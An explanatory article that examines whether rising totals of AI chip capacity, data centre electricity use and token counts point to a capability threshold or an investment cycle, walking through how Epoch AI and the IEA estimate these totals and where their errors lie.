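# Do Totals of AI Compute, Energy and Tokens Signal a Capability Threshold or an Investment Cycle?

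## What is being counted, and what the dispute is about

AI models run on specialised chips that perform very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, where the models read and write text, images and sound in small units called tokens. Since about 2023, analysts, energy agencies and the companies themselves have published estimates of total computing capacity, data centres' electricity use and the number of tokens processed. These estimates have risen steeply. Some people interpret the rise as a sign that AI is nearing a capability threshold, a level of ability beyond which its effects or its further progress change sharply. Others interpret it as the expansion phase of an investment cycle, in which expected demand and easy finance push up capital spending, which later slows or falls.

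### The three totals

Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most common in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research group Epoch AI, converts each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips take time to deploy after they are sold.

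The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that all data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). That was about 1.5% of world electricity demand, based on figures in the IEA's *Artificial intelligence*.

Tokens are harder to total because there are no comprehensive worldwide statistics on AI use. Individual companies announce their own counts. Google's had reached 3.2 quadrillion a month by May 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Google's Token Processing*.

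These totals cover different things, and none of them isolates the most advanced AI. The electricity figure includes data centres that run no AI. The chip figure includes chips used to rank posts and advertisements on social media. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Google's token count combines its Gemini models with automatic summaries in Search and features in YouTube and office software.

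### Stocks, flows, power and energy

A stock is an amount that exists at a given date, and a flow is an amount added over a period. The installed stock of chips can keep growing well after quarterly additions have started to fall. Suppose a company buys 10 chips in one quarter, then 20, then 20, then 15. Its purchases level off and then fall, but the number it owns rises from 10 to 30 to 50 to 65. Quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 show a similar pattern for one generation of Nvidia chips. Sales of the H100 and its close relative the H200 fell by 14% between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, from about 791,000 to 681,000, as a newer model arrived, but the cumulative number sold still rose by 23%, to about 3.6 million.

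Computing capacity is also a speed, and people easily confuse it with an amount of work. A machine that performs 10 operations a second performs 600 in a minute. The 20 million H100-equivalents measure speed, while figures for training a single model usually measure work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times totals of 18 quintillion operations for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for its GPT-6 Astra in 2026. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. At that speed, an octillion operations would take one H100 some 16,000 years, 100,000 of them about two months, and all 20 million H100-equivalents about seven hours. Real chips run well below their peak, so the true times are longer, but the gap between two months and seven hours suggests how loosely the world's capacity constrains any single training run. How much of that capacity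 a developer can get, and for how long, matters at least as much.

For electricity, the distinction is between power, the rate at which a facility draws electricity, measured in watts, and energy, the amount it uses over time, measured in watt-hours. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so it uses about 24 kilowatt-hours in a day of constant work. A gigawatt (a billion watts) drawn continuously for the 8,760 hours of a year comes to 8.76 terawatt-hours. The 485 terawatt-hours of 2025 therefore correspond to an average draw of about 55 gigawatts.

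Companies tend to announce a site's power capacity, in gigawatts, which is only an upper limit on its electricity use. The IEA compares the yearly consumption of a 100-megawatt data centre to that of 100,000 households, which holds only if the site runs at full capacity all year. New sites often draw less, because operators add servers gradually, as the IEA notes, and often request a larger grid connection than they need at first.

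Power is also a poor measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that their computing capacity grew about seventeenfold over the same two years, from 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

The last distinction is between training and inference. Training fits a model's internal numbers to data. Inference is the use of the model afterwards to answer a question or carry out a task. A training run ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the model. Google's token count measures inference, while the octillion operations for GPT-6 Astra went into training. The total of chips covers both, but it may describe one better than the other, because the speed of inference depends heavily on memory and communication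 between chips as well as on arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares arithmetic capacity with capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps. Across much the same hardware, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. If the yearly factor is g, a quantity that starts at y₀ stands at y₀ × g^(t/12) after t months. The doubling time T is the value of t at which g^(t/12) equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

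T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

For g = 2, the formula gives a doubling time of 12 months. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which gives a doubling time of about nine months. The formula is also useful for checking slogans. In November 2025 a Google executive showed employees a slide that called for AI compute to double every six months and for "the next 1000x in 4-5 years", according to OODA Loop's *Google must double AI compute every 6 months to meet demand*. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, which would take five years at six months each. Reaching it in four years would require a doubling every 4.8 months.

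The table applies the formula to growth figures from the IEA, Epoch AI and Google's announcements.

| Quantity | Period | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use, all data centres | 2025 | 1.17 | 53 months |
| Electricity use, AI-focused data centres | 2025 | 1.5 | 21 months |
| Quarterly additions of computing capacity | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Installed stock of computing capacity | 2025 | 3 | 7.6 months |
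| Google's monthly tokens | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7 | 4.4 months |

All five rows describe the same boom, but their doubling times range from about four months to more than four years. Saying that "AI is doubling" every so many months therefore means little unless the speaker names the quantity.

On a logarithmic chart, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary chart, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The logarithm of y₀ × g^(t/12) is log y₀ + (t/12) × log g, which is the equation of a straight line with a slope proportional to log g. Steady exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which is steeper when growth is faster and bends when the growth rate changes.

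Exponential growth seems to have a turning point when it is plotted on a linear scale, whether or not the growth rate has changed. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years. On a chart of that decade, it looks flat for the first five years, when it stays within the bottom 3% or so, and then seems to take off. If the chart is extended by another five years, to 32,768, the whole first decade falls within the bottom 3% or so, and the apparent turning point moves later.

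*This AI Chart Will Shock You*, an investor newsletter from Wide Moat Research, is a clear example of the mistake. It describes an "inflection point around early 2024, when the curve starts to go vertical" in a chart of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. It then calls the curve a classic example of exponential growth, but an exponential curve has no inflection point. By Epoch AI's estimates, growth in quarterly additions was slowing around that date, from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

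### A jump, a faster rate, or an acceleration

Even someone who reads the charts correctly can confuse three different events. The first is a jump in level, where the quantity rises sharply once and then grows at its old rate. The second is a lasting change in the growth rate. The third is growth that keeps accelerating, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, the growth can be hyperbolic, meaning that its formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Here is an invented quantity that doubles every year until year 2 and then follows one of four paths.

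| Path | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Jump in level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Lasting faster rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 36 | 108 |
| Continuing acceleration | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 48 | 240 |

In year 3 the lower three rows are identical. An observer then would know that the quantity had tripled instead of doubling, but could not tell which event was under way. By year 5 the largest of the three values is five times the smallest. On a logarithmic chart, the jump appears as two parallel lines with a step between them, the faster rate as a single bend, and the acceleration as a line that keeps curving upwards.

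Observers of real data are often in the same position as in year 3. Broadcom and Google make Google's TPU chips together, and the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Four such quarters in a row would mean sixteenfold growth in a year. But part of the increase came from a shift to a more powerful chip, which may well be a one-time jump.

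The surge of 2023 looks more like a jump than like either of the alternatives. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled that year, after the launch of ChatGPT, and then grew by about 70% a year. This series begins only in 2022, so it is difficult to tell whether 70% is faster than growth before the surge. The quarterly additions since 2024 show no acceleration. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant, and a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips may explain them.

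### The two readings

On the threshold reading, the totals matter because computing is a main input to AI ability. With more of it, developers can train stronger models and run more copies of them for longer. At some point, on this reading, the models can do enough of the economy's work, or enough of AI research, to alter the pace of change. Rising use is then evidence that the models are already becoming much more useful. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for example, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI links to demand for coding and agentic tasks.

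On the investment-cycle reading, the totals mainly record spending. Companies order chips and buildings only while they expect demand and can raise the money. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure (capex), their spending on long-lived assets, exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise by 75% in 2026. In the IEA's view, data centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, which makes the pace of building sensitive to investor sentiment.

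The threshold reading is about what AI will be able to do, and the investment-cycle reading is about how people pay for it, so either or both could be true. An investment boom can fund AI that crosses a capability threshold and still ruin many of its investors. It can also collapse without AI having crossed one. Or AI could cross a threshold and earn enough to pay for the build-out, with no slump afterwards.

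The two are connected in one respect. Epoch AI argues that if the leading developers come to use most of the world's AI computing, worldwide capex would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, for them to keep quadrupling their own capacity annually. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the growth of computing has to slow, although flat spending would still add to the stock of computing for years.

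Both readings could also be wrong. Capacity might grow for a long time at a rate that revenue supports, while AI improves gradually and passes no sharp threshold. Some of the steepness in the totals may also come from how the data were compiled. Epoch AI's series starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, mainly because better information became available over time. Quarterly additions across all rows of its January 2026 table rose by 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, but by 30% for Nvidia and Google, the only two companies with entries in both quarters.

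## How totals of AI computing capacity are estimated

Epoch AI's series start in different years partly because chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell. They do publish revenue, and the methodology that Epoch AI gives for its *AI Chip Sales* database works backwards from revenue wherever it can. For each model of chip in each quarter, the calculation is

H100-equivalents = (revenue ÷ average price) × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed).

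The cumulative total is the sum of computing capacity across all chip models and quarters. Revenue and peak speeds are mostly public. Most of the uncertainty comes from average prices and how each company's revenue divides among its chips, which are mostly not public.

### From Nvidia's revenue to its chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, and its accounts are the most useful for estimating computing capacity. Nvidia reports "compute" revenue separately from networking revenue, which comes from the cables and switches that connect chips. Compute revenue was $38.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2024 and $102.3 billion in the next. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

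Dividing this revenue among chip models takes more judgement, because Nvidia gives no consistent breakdown. Its executives sometimes mention figures when they comment on quarterly earnings, but the split has to be estimated for the periods in between. Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200 (together called Hopper), earned $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of the total. In the next quarter its share was "nearly 70%".

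Reported prices for the H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, and some include parts of the surrounding server. For 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000. If Nvidia sold $30 billion worth of H100s, that would be 1.2 million chips at $25,000 each, 28% more than the 0.94 million at $32,000.

If the assumed chip price is wrong by the same proportion in every quarter, the error distorts the total but not its growth. But Epoch AI's central estimate of the H100's price falls from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, so assuming a constant price would understate growth in the number of chips by about a sixth over those two years. Dividing revenue incorrectly among chip models can also distort growth. According to Epoch AI's figures on performance per dollar, a dollar spent on the GB200, a Blackwell product, bought 1.76 times as much computing power in late 2025 as a dollar spent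 on an H100. Assigning too little revenue to a new generation therefore makes capacity appear to grow more slowly than it did.

The last step, converting chip counts to H100-equivalents, can change a chip's share of the total a good deal. According to the sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia sold an estimated 325,000 H20s and 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024. The H20 is a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls on China. It counts as 0.15 of an H100, so the H20s added only 49,000 H100-equivalents.

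Nvidia has given outsiders one good opportunity to check the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so his figure amounts to 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The Hopper estimate is closer, but it is a weaker test because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices partly to fit Huang's statement. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may be too high, that cheaper versions of the chip may have sold better than it assumed, or that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

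The two errors only partly cancel, because a Blackwell chip is much faster than a Hopper. Epoch AI's prices and performance figures imply that a GB200 counts for roughly 2.5 H100s. If the 460,000 missing Blackwells were all GB200s, they would add about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, and removing the surplus Hoppers would subtract 0.3 million. The model would have missed about 5% of all the capacity sold by then, which is small compared with a total that triples in a year.

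### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Google designs its TPU chips and buys them from Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom chips make up about 65–70% of its AI semiconductor revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion for that year. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that came from Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

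No outside buyer paid for TPUs in this period, so they have no market price. Epoch AI estimates the price by adding up the costs of the processor, its memory, the packaging that joins them, and the remaining assembly, then dividing the total by (1 − m), where m is Broadcom's gross margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, and the price is 43% higher at the top of that range than at the bottom. For the TPUv7, the method gives a price of about $12,000. Outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000, and at $8,000 the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

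The main evidence for the number of Trainium2 chips is one sentence from Amazon, which said in February 2026 that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million. That could mean the chips had arrived or that they were running. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million and noted in its table that it was "relatively confident" shipments had exceeded 2 million. Epoch's correction removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents. An error of that size is less than 4% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that all companies had sold by the end of 2025, but it would badly distort any claim about Amazon alone.

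Huawei's chip counts come from outside analysts, who disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the faster 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 Ascend chips in total, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Using the same speed for each chip model, Bernstein's counts would give about 390,000. Epoch's interval seems too narrow, since it leaves out a reputable estimate.

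The rest of the database adds little to the total. AMD does not regularly report its AI chips separately from its ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI relies on occasional remarks, such as that AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, unusually publishes its unit sales. It sold about 110,000 of its main AI chip in 2025, but these amount to only about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The database omits Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, as well as chips from Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the omitted chips together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, partly because it believes it would have heard of anything larger.

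Epoch AI's 90% intervals for most entries run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. If the errors for different chips are independent, some will cancel in the total, but errors with a common cause, such as press reports that consistently overstate prices, will not cancel.

### Errors that change the growth rate

The two readings differ mostly over growth, so errors that vary over time matter most. One such error arises because some series start late. AMD's entries, for example, begin in 2024, although it released one of the chips they cover in 2021. Growth rates that span the end of 2023 are therefore too high. Rates that begin in 2024, such as the 2.5-fold yearly growth in quarterly additions, avoid this problem.

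A smaller distortion arises when Epoch AI has evidence only for a whole year and divides the total evenly into quarters. The January 2026 version of its table lists sales of 112,500 Huawei chips and 125,000 Amazon Trainium2s in each of the first three quarters of 2024, even though the Trainium2 launched only late that year. Dividing Huawei's annual totals evenly gives 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in 2024 and 132,500 in 2025, so its output appears flat within each year and almost triples between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

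Fiscal calendars also make the timing of sales less certain. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in January, April, July and October, so an estimate of its sales for October to December has to combine a third of one fiscal quarter with two-thirds of the next. Epoch AI assumes that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. When a new chip launches near the end of a fiscal quarter, this assumption places some of its sales before the launch. For example, the table lists about 6,100 H100s in July to September 2022, although the methodology dates the first shipments to "by October 2022". This is probably because October belongs to a fiscal quarter that began in August. The effect is trivial over several years, but it blurs the date of any sudden change.

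The database never removes a chip, so its total is cumulative sales, including any older chips that no longer work. Epoch AI argues that this hardly matters while sales grow so fast, and its table supports this. The table's entries for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, they would have made up about 8% of the 20 million total.

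This argument depends on rapid growth continuing. If cumulative sales grow by a factor g each year and chips last L years, the share of all chips ever sold that are past their lifetime is 1/g^L. For chips that last four years, that share is 1/81, or about 1%, if cumulative sales triple each year, and 35% if they grow 30% a year. If growth slowed, retirement would begin to matter, and a total that ignored it would understate the slowdown.

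Deployment lag, the time between a chip's sale and its first use, has a larger effect on the level. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The low figure is the total sold by two quarters earlier, and the high figure is the total sold by one quarter earlier. The evidence on the lag is thin. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said installation took weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a chip reaches a server manufacturer, in which case the lag also includes the time before the chip gets to a data centre.

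A constant lag between chips being sold and running shifts the whole capacity curve to the right without changing its slope, but a changing lag alters growth. If cumulative sales triple in a year while the lag lengthens from three months to six, running capacity reflects only nine months of sales growth and rises by a factor of 3^(9/12), or about 2.3. If the lag instead shortens from six months to three, running capacity rises about 3.9-fold. Chips waiting for power would lengthen the lag, and sales figures alone would not show this.

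### Adding up unlike chips

Even perfect chip counts would leave what economists call an index-number problem, because unlike chips have to be weighted before they can be added, and the growth of the total depends on the weights. The H100-equivalent weights each chip by its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. Other weights would give a different growth rate because the mix of chips keeps changing. If the mix stayed the same, any weights would give the same rate. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in 2026 while the number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, which means the average chip became about 21% faster.

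Peak speed is a reasonable weight for many purposes. The choice of 8-bit numbers matters less than it might seem, because halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI. Real workloads reach only part of the peak, often a third to a half when engineers have optimised them well, but this would not affect the growth rate if that fraction stayed constant.

The more serious omission is memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but the database puts them in one row because their arithmetic speeds are so similar. Buying H200s instead of H100s therefore doesn't raise the total, even though each H200 can fit larger models.

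Memory matters especially for inference. To produce each token, the hardware must fetch a large part of the model's internal numbers from memory, along with stored results for the text so far. It does relatively little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed often limits how fast it can produce tokens. Large models must also be spread over many chips, which exchange results at every step. AI agents add to the load because they work with long records of what they have already done. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models an ordinary request as 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and agentic requests as 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens with the same output.

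For this reason, Li (2026) introduced an alternative set of weights in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The Inference Performance Index combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. Li applied it to the sales data and reported 4.6-fold growth in a year for agentic inference, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations.

With both kinds of capacity set to 1 at the start of the year, agentic capacity grew by 3.6 by the end and 8-bit capacity by 1.6. If both figures describe the installed stock, and the older chips kept their capacity, the added chips offered 3.6 ÷ 1.6, or 2.25, times as much agentic inference per unit of 8-bit speed as the older ones. The newer hardware had therefore improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

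Nvidia's shift to large linked systems probably explains a good part of this. Blackwell chips mostly come in racks of 72 that work closely together, and by the end of 2025 the GB200 and GB300 made up roughly 40% of the world's supply by peak speed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, measures how many coding agents a system can run at once per megawatt while each agent still responds fast enough. Nvidia reports that on this test a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, and credits the links among the 72 chips. This figure is a vendor's best case for one model and one set of speed targets, so it is a poor guide to the average data centre. But it shows how far two systems' relative performance on a particular task can differ from the ratio of their peak speeds.

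No single measure could replace peak speed for every chip. Another Epoch AI series tracks the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped, which is the rate at which they can read data from their separate memory modules. This total has grown 4.1-fold a year. But *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that chips from the start-up Groq would count as zero because they have no such modules, even though their on-chip memory lets them move data about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's B200.

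The right weights therefore depend on the question. An inference index is the better guide to how many agents the world could run, and by that measure H100-equivalents appear to have understated recent growth. Arithmetic speed is the better guide to the size of the largest possible training run. Dollars are more useful than either for measuring how much investors have at stake.

### Counting data centres instead of sales

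Another approach is to estimate capacity from the data centres where the chips are installed. Epoch AI maintains a database of large AI data centres, using satellite images, permits and company statements. It covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. A site's power capacity indicates roughly how many chips it can hold. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need power. A one-gigawatt site full of H100s would therefore hold about 700,000 of them. Newer chips perform more computation per watt, so converting power to computing capacity also requires knowing or guessing which chips a site uses.

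This method covers buildings where chips can run, so it avoids much of the deployment lag. It also gives a firm minimum, but it is a much weaker guide to the total, as Epoch AI's first attempt to count Amazon's chips illustrates. At the end of 2025 it estimated that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million Trainium2s in total. To estimate Amazon's total, it assumed that these sites held 70–85% of the Trainium2s that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60–90% of all Trainium2s. Dividing by both shares gave a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, near the bottom of that range. The estimate for the two sites may well have been sound, but the guesses about chips elsewhere left a twofold range.

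Earlier catalogues were less complete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset included 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity. It found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. This trend may not match the trend for all machines.

The total capacity of the sites in a catalogue can grow because researchers find more existing sites, so its growth is not a reliable measure of growth in the world's capacity. If researchers raised their coverage from 15% to 44%, the total would almost triple without anyone installing a chip. Calculating coverage also requires an independent estimate of world capacity, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* based on chip production and sales. A count of data centres can catch errors in parts of that sales-based estimate,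 such as the figures for one company or country, but it cannot yet replace the estimate.

A third method uses customs records to track chips by country. Epoch AI combines these records with data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Among individual sites, Epoch AI puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, while Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of that.

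### How much of the total the leading labs use

The threshold reading is mainly about the most capable models, which a handful of developers train. These developers' share of the world's computing capacity is harder to estimate than the total, because they rent much of the capacity they use and because Google and Meta also use their chips for other things. Epoch AI calls its figures for the end of 2025 tentative.

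| Developer | Estimated capacity (H100-equivalents) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Its disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's power capacity, and an Amazon campus in Indiana |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Its data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's roughly 4 million | Google's statement that its cloud business gets about half |
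| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million, less deployment lag | Outside estimates of how Meta divides its chips |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the capacity then running, and the labs at Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add as much as 5%. The five labs' combined share is therefore less than half. The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because a separate calculation from its reported $16 billion of spending on cloud computing gives a similar result. The Google and Meta figures depend on rough guesses about how each company divides its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced regular estimates for five leading developers, which should make changes in their shares easier to follow.

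The world total does not show how computing capacity shifts between companies. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. Anthropic had little more than a million H100-equivalents before the deal, so this was a large gain for the company, but it added nothing to the world's capacity.

A developer's capacity equals the world's capacity multiplied by the developer's share, so it can outgrow the total only while its share is rising. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI works through a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and keep outgrowing the total by that ratio. After t years their share is 20% × (4/3)^t, which doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80% in the fifth year and reaches 100% after about five and a half. In practice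 their share would stop rising sooner, because other developers and other uses of AI also need chips. If all five labs started at a combined 45% and grew at the same relative pace, their share would reach 100% in less than three years.

This makes the total a poor early indicator of what the leading labs can do. Suppose that growth in the world's capacity slowed from threefold to twofold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic could still quadruple their own capacity each year by raising their combined share from 20% to 40% and then to 80%. For about two years, the total would show a marked slowdown while the two companies' capacity grew as fast as before. Their growth would then have to fall abruptly, even if the total kept doubling, because their share could not double again.

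## How totals of AI electricity use are estimated

Counts of chips also lead to estimates of electricity use, because manufacturers publish how much power each chip can draw. The basic formula is

electricity use = number of chips × rated power × overhead × utilisation × hours.

Overhead is the ratio of a whole data centre's power to that of its AI chips. Utilisation here means the average draw as a share of the maximum. A million chips rated at 1,000 watts each can draw 1 gigawatt. With an overhead of 2.5, the whole site can draw 2.5 gigawatts, and at 60% utilisation it draws an average of 1.5 gigawatts. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to about 13 terawatt-hours.

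The rated power of AI chips is public, but overhead and utilisation are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. It uses an overhead of 2.5, based on a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 servers, so the chips take 40% of a site's power. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts the chips' share in the largest data centres at 50–60%, which implies an overhead of 1.7 to 2. At 1.7, the same chips would need about 20 gigawatts.

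### The International Energy Agency's model

Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, set out the model behind the IEA's totals. It applies the same logic to all the equipment in data centres, using a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed over two decades. The modellers take figures for server shipments from market research firms and work out how many servers are still in service. They calculate a server's average power as

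P = P_idle + u × (P_max − P_idle),

where P_idle is its draw when it does no useful work, P_max is its highest draw in operation, and u is the share of its computing capacity in use. A server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at most therefore averages 6 kilowatts when half its capacity is in use. Halving the workload does not halve the electricity.

The modellers then add the electricity used by storage and networking equipment, and multiply the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of all the electricity a site uses to the electricity its computing equipment uses. They do this separately for three types of data centre. Hyperscale sites belong to the largest technology companies, colocation sites rent out space or servers, and enterprise sites serve the organisation that owns them. These are the results for 2025.

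| Type | Installed capacity (GW) | PUE | Average draw as share of capacity | Electricity use (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 44 | 1.13 | 52% | 200 |
| Colocation and service provider | 41 | 1.49 | 47% | 170 |
| Enterprise | 29 | 1.89 | 45% | 115 |
| All data centres | 114 | 1.38 | 48% | 485 |

If the 114 gigawatts of installed capacity had run at full power all year, they would have used about 1,000 terawatt-hours, or 8.76 per gigawatt. They actually used about 4.3 terawatt-hours per gigawatt, less than half that. Use per gigawatt of announced capacity would be even lower, because the model counts only installed equipment.

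The average draw is more an assumption than a measurement. Spencer and Singh take estimates of servers' lifetimes, power draw and utilisation in the United States and apply them worldwide. If the true average were 53% of capacity instead of 48%, the total would be about 535 terawatt-hours. Such an error affects the estimated growth rate less, as long as it stays the same from year to year. The IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, from 416 to 485 terawatt-hours, while its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in all electricity demand at 3%.

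To estimate AI's electricity use, the IEA classifies whole data centres instead of individual tasks. An AI-focused data centre has many servers with specialised AI chips. Electricity use at these sites rose by about 50% in 2025, and Ritchie puts it at 155 terawatt-hours, about a third of the total. This category includes ordinary servers and storage at these sites but excludes AI that runs elsewhere.

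A different way of counting AI's electricity use gives a much smaller figure. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* cites a separate study for the IEA in which AI accounted for 5–15% of data centres' power use in recent years. By comparison, growth of 50% in 2025 implies that AI-focused data centres used about 103 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 25% of that year's total for all data centres.

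### Company reports, meters and construction projects

The companies that run the servers know how much electricity they use, but they publish little of this data. Spencer and Singh estimate from company reports that the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta used 110 terawatt-hours in 2024, 20% more than a year earlier. This is only about a quarter of the world total for data centres, and the Amazon part is inferred from figures on water use. Company reports also arrive late. None of the four had published figures for 2025 when the IEA finished its report in April 2026.

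Utility meters measure the electricity a site uses, whereas models only estimate it. But each utility covers only its own area, and its meters cannot distinguish AI from other computing. Access to the data is also limited, since open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. According to FlowingData's *Unknowable energy footprint* (2025), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley judged that technology companies, data centre operators, utilities and hardware makers disclose too little for reasonable projections of future demand.

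A third approach starts from construction projects. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, adds up existing and announced sites in the United States and makes assumptions about how many will be finished and how heavily they will be used. Its estimate for 2024 is 177–192 terawatt-hours, and the IEA's is 183, according to Mytton's comparison of US estimates in *AI data center energy in 2026*. Mytton concludes that the historical numbers now broadly agree.

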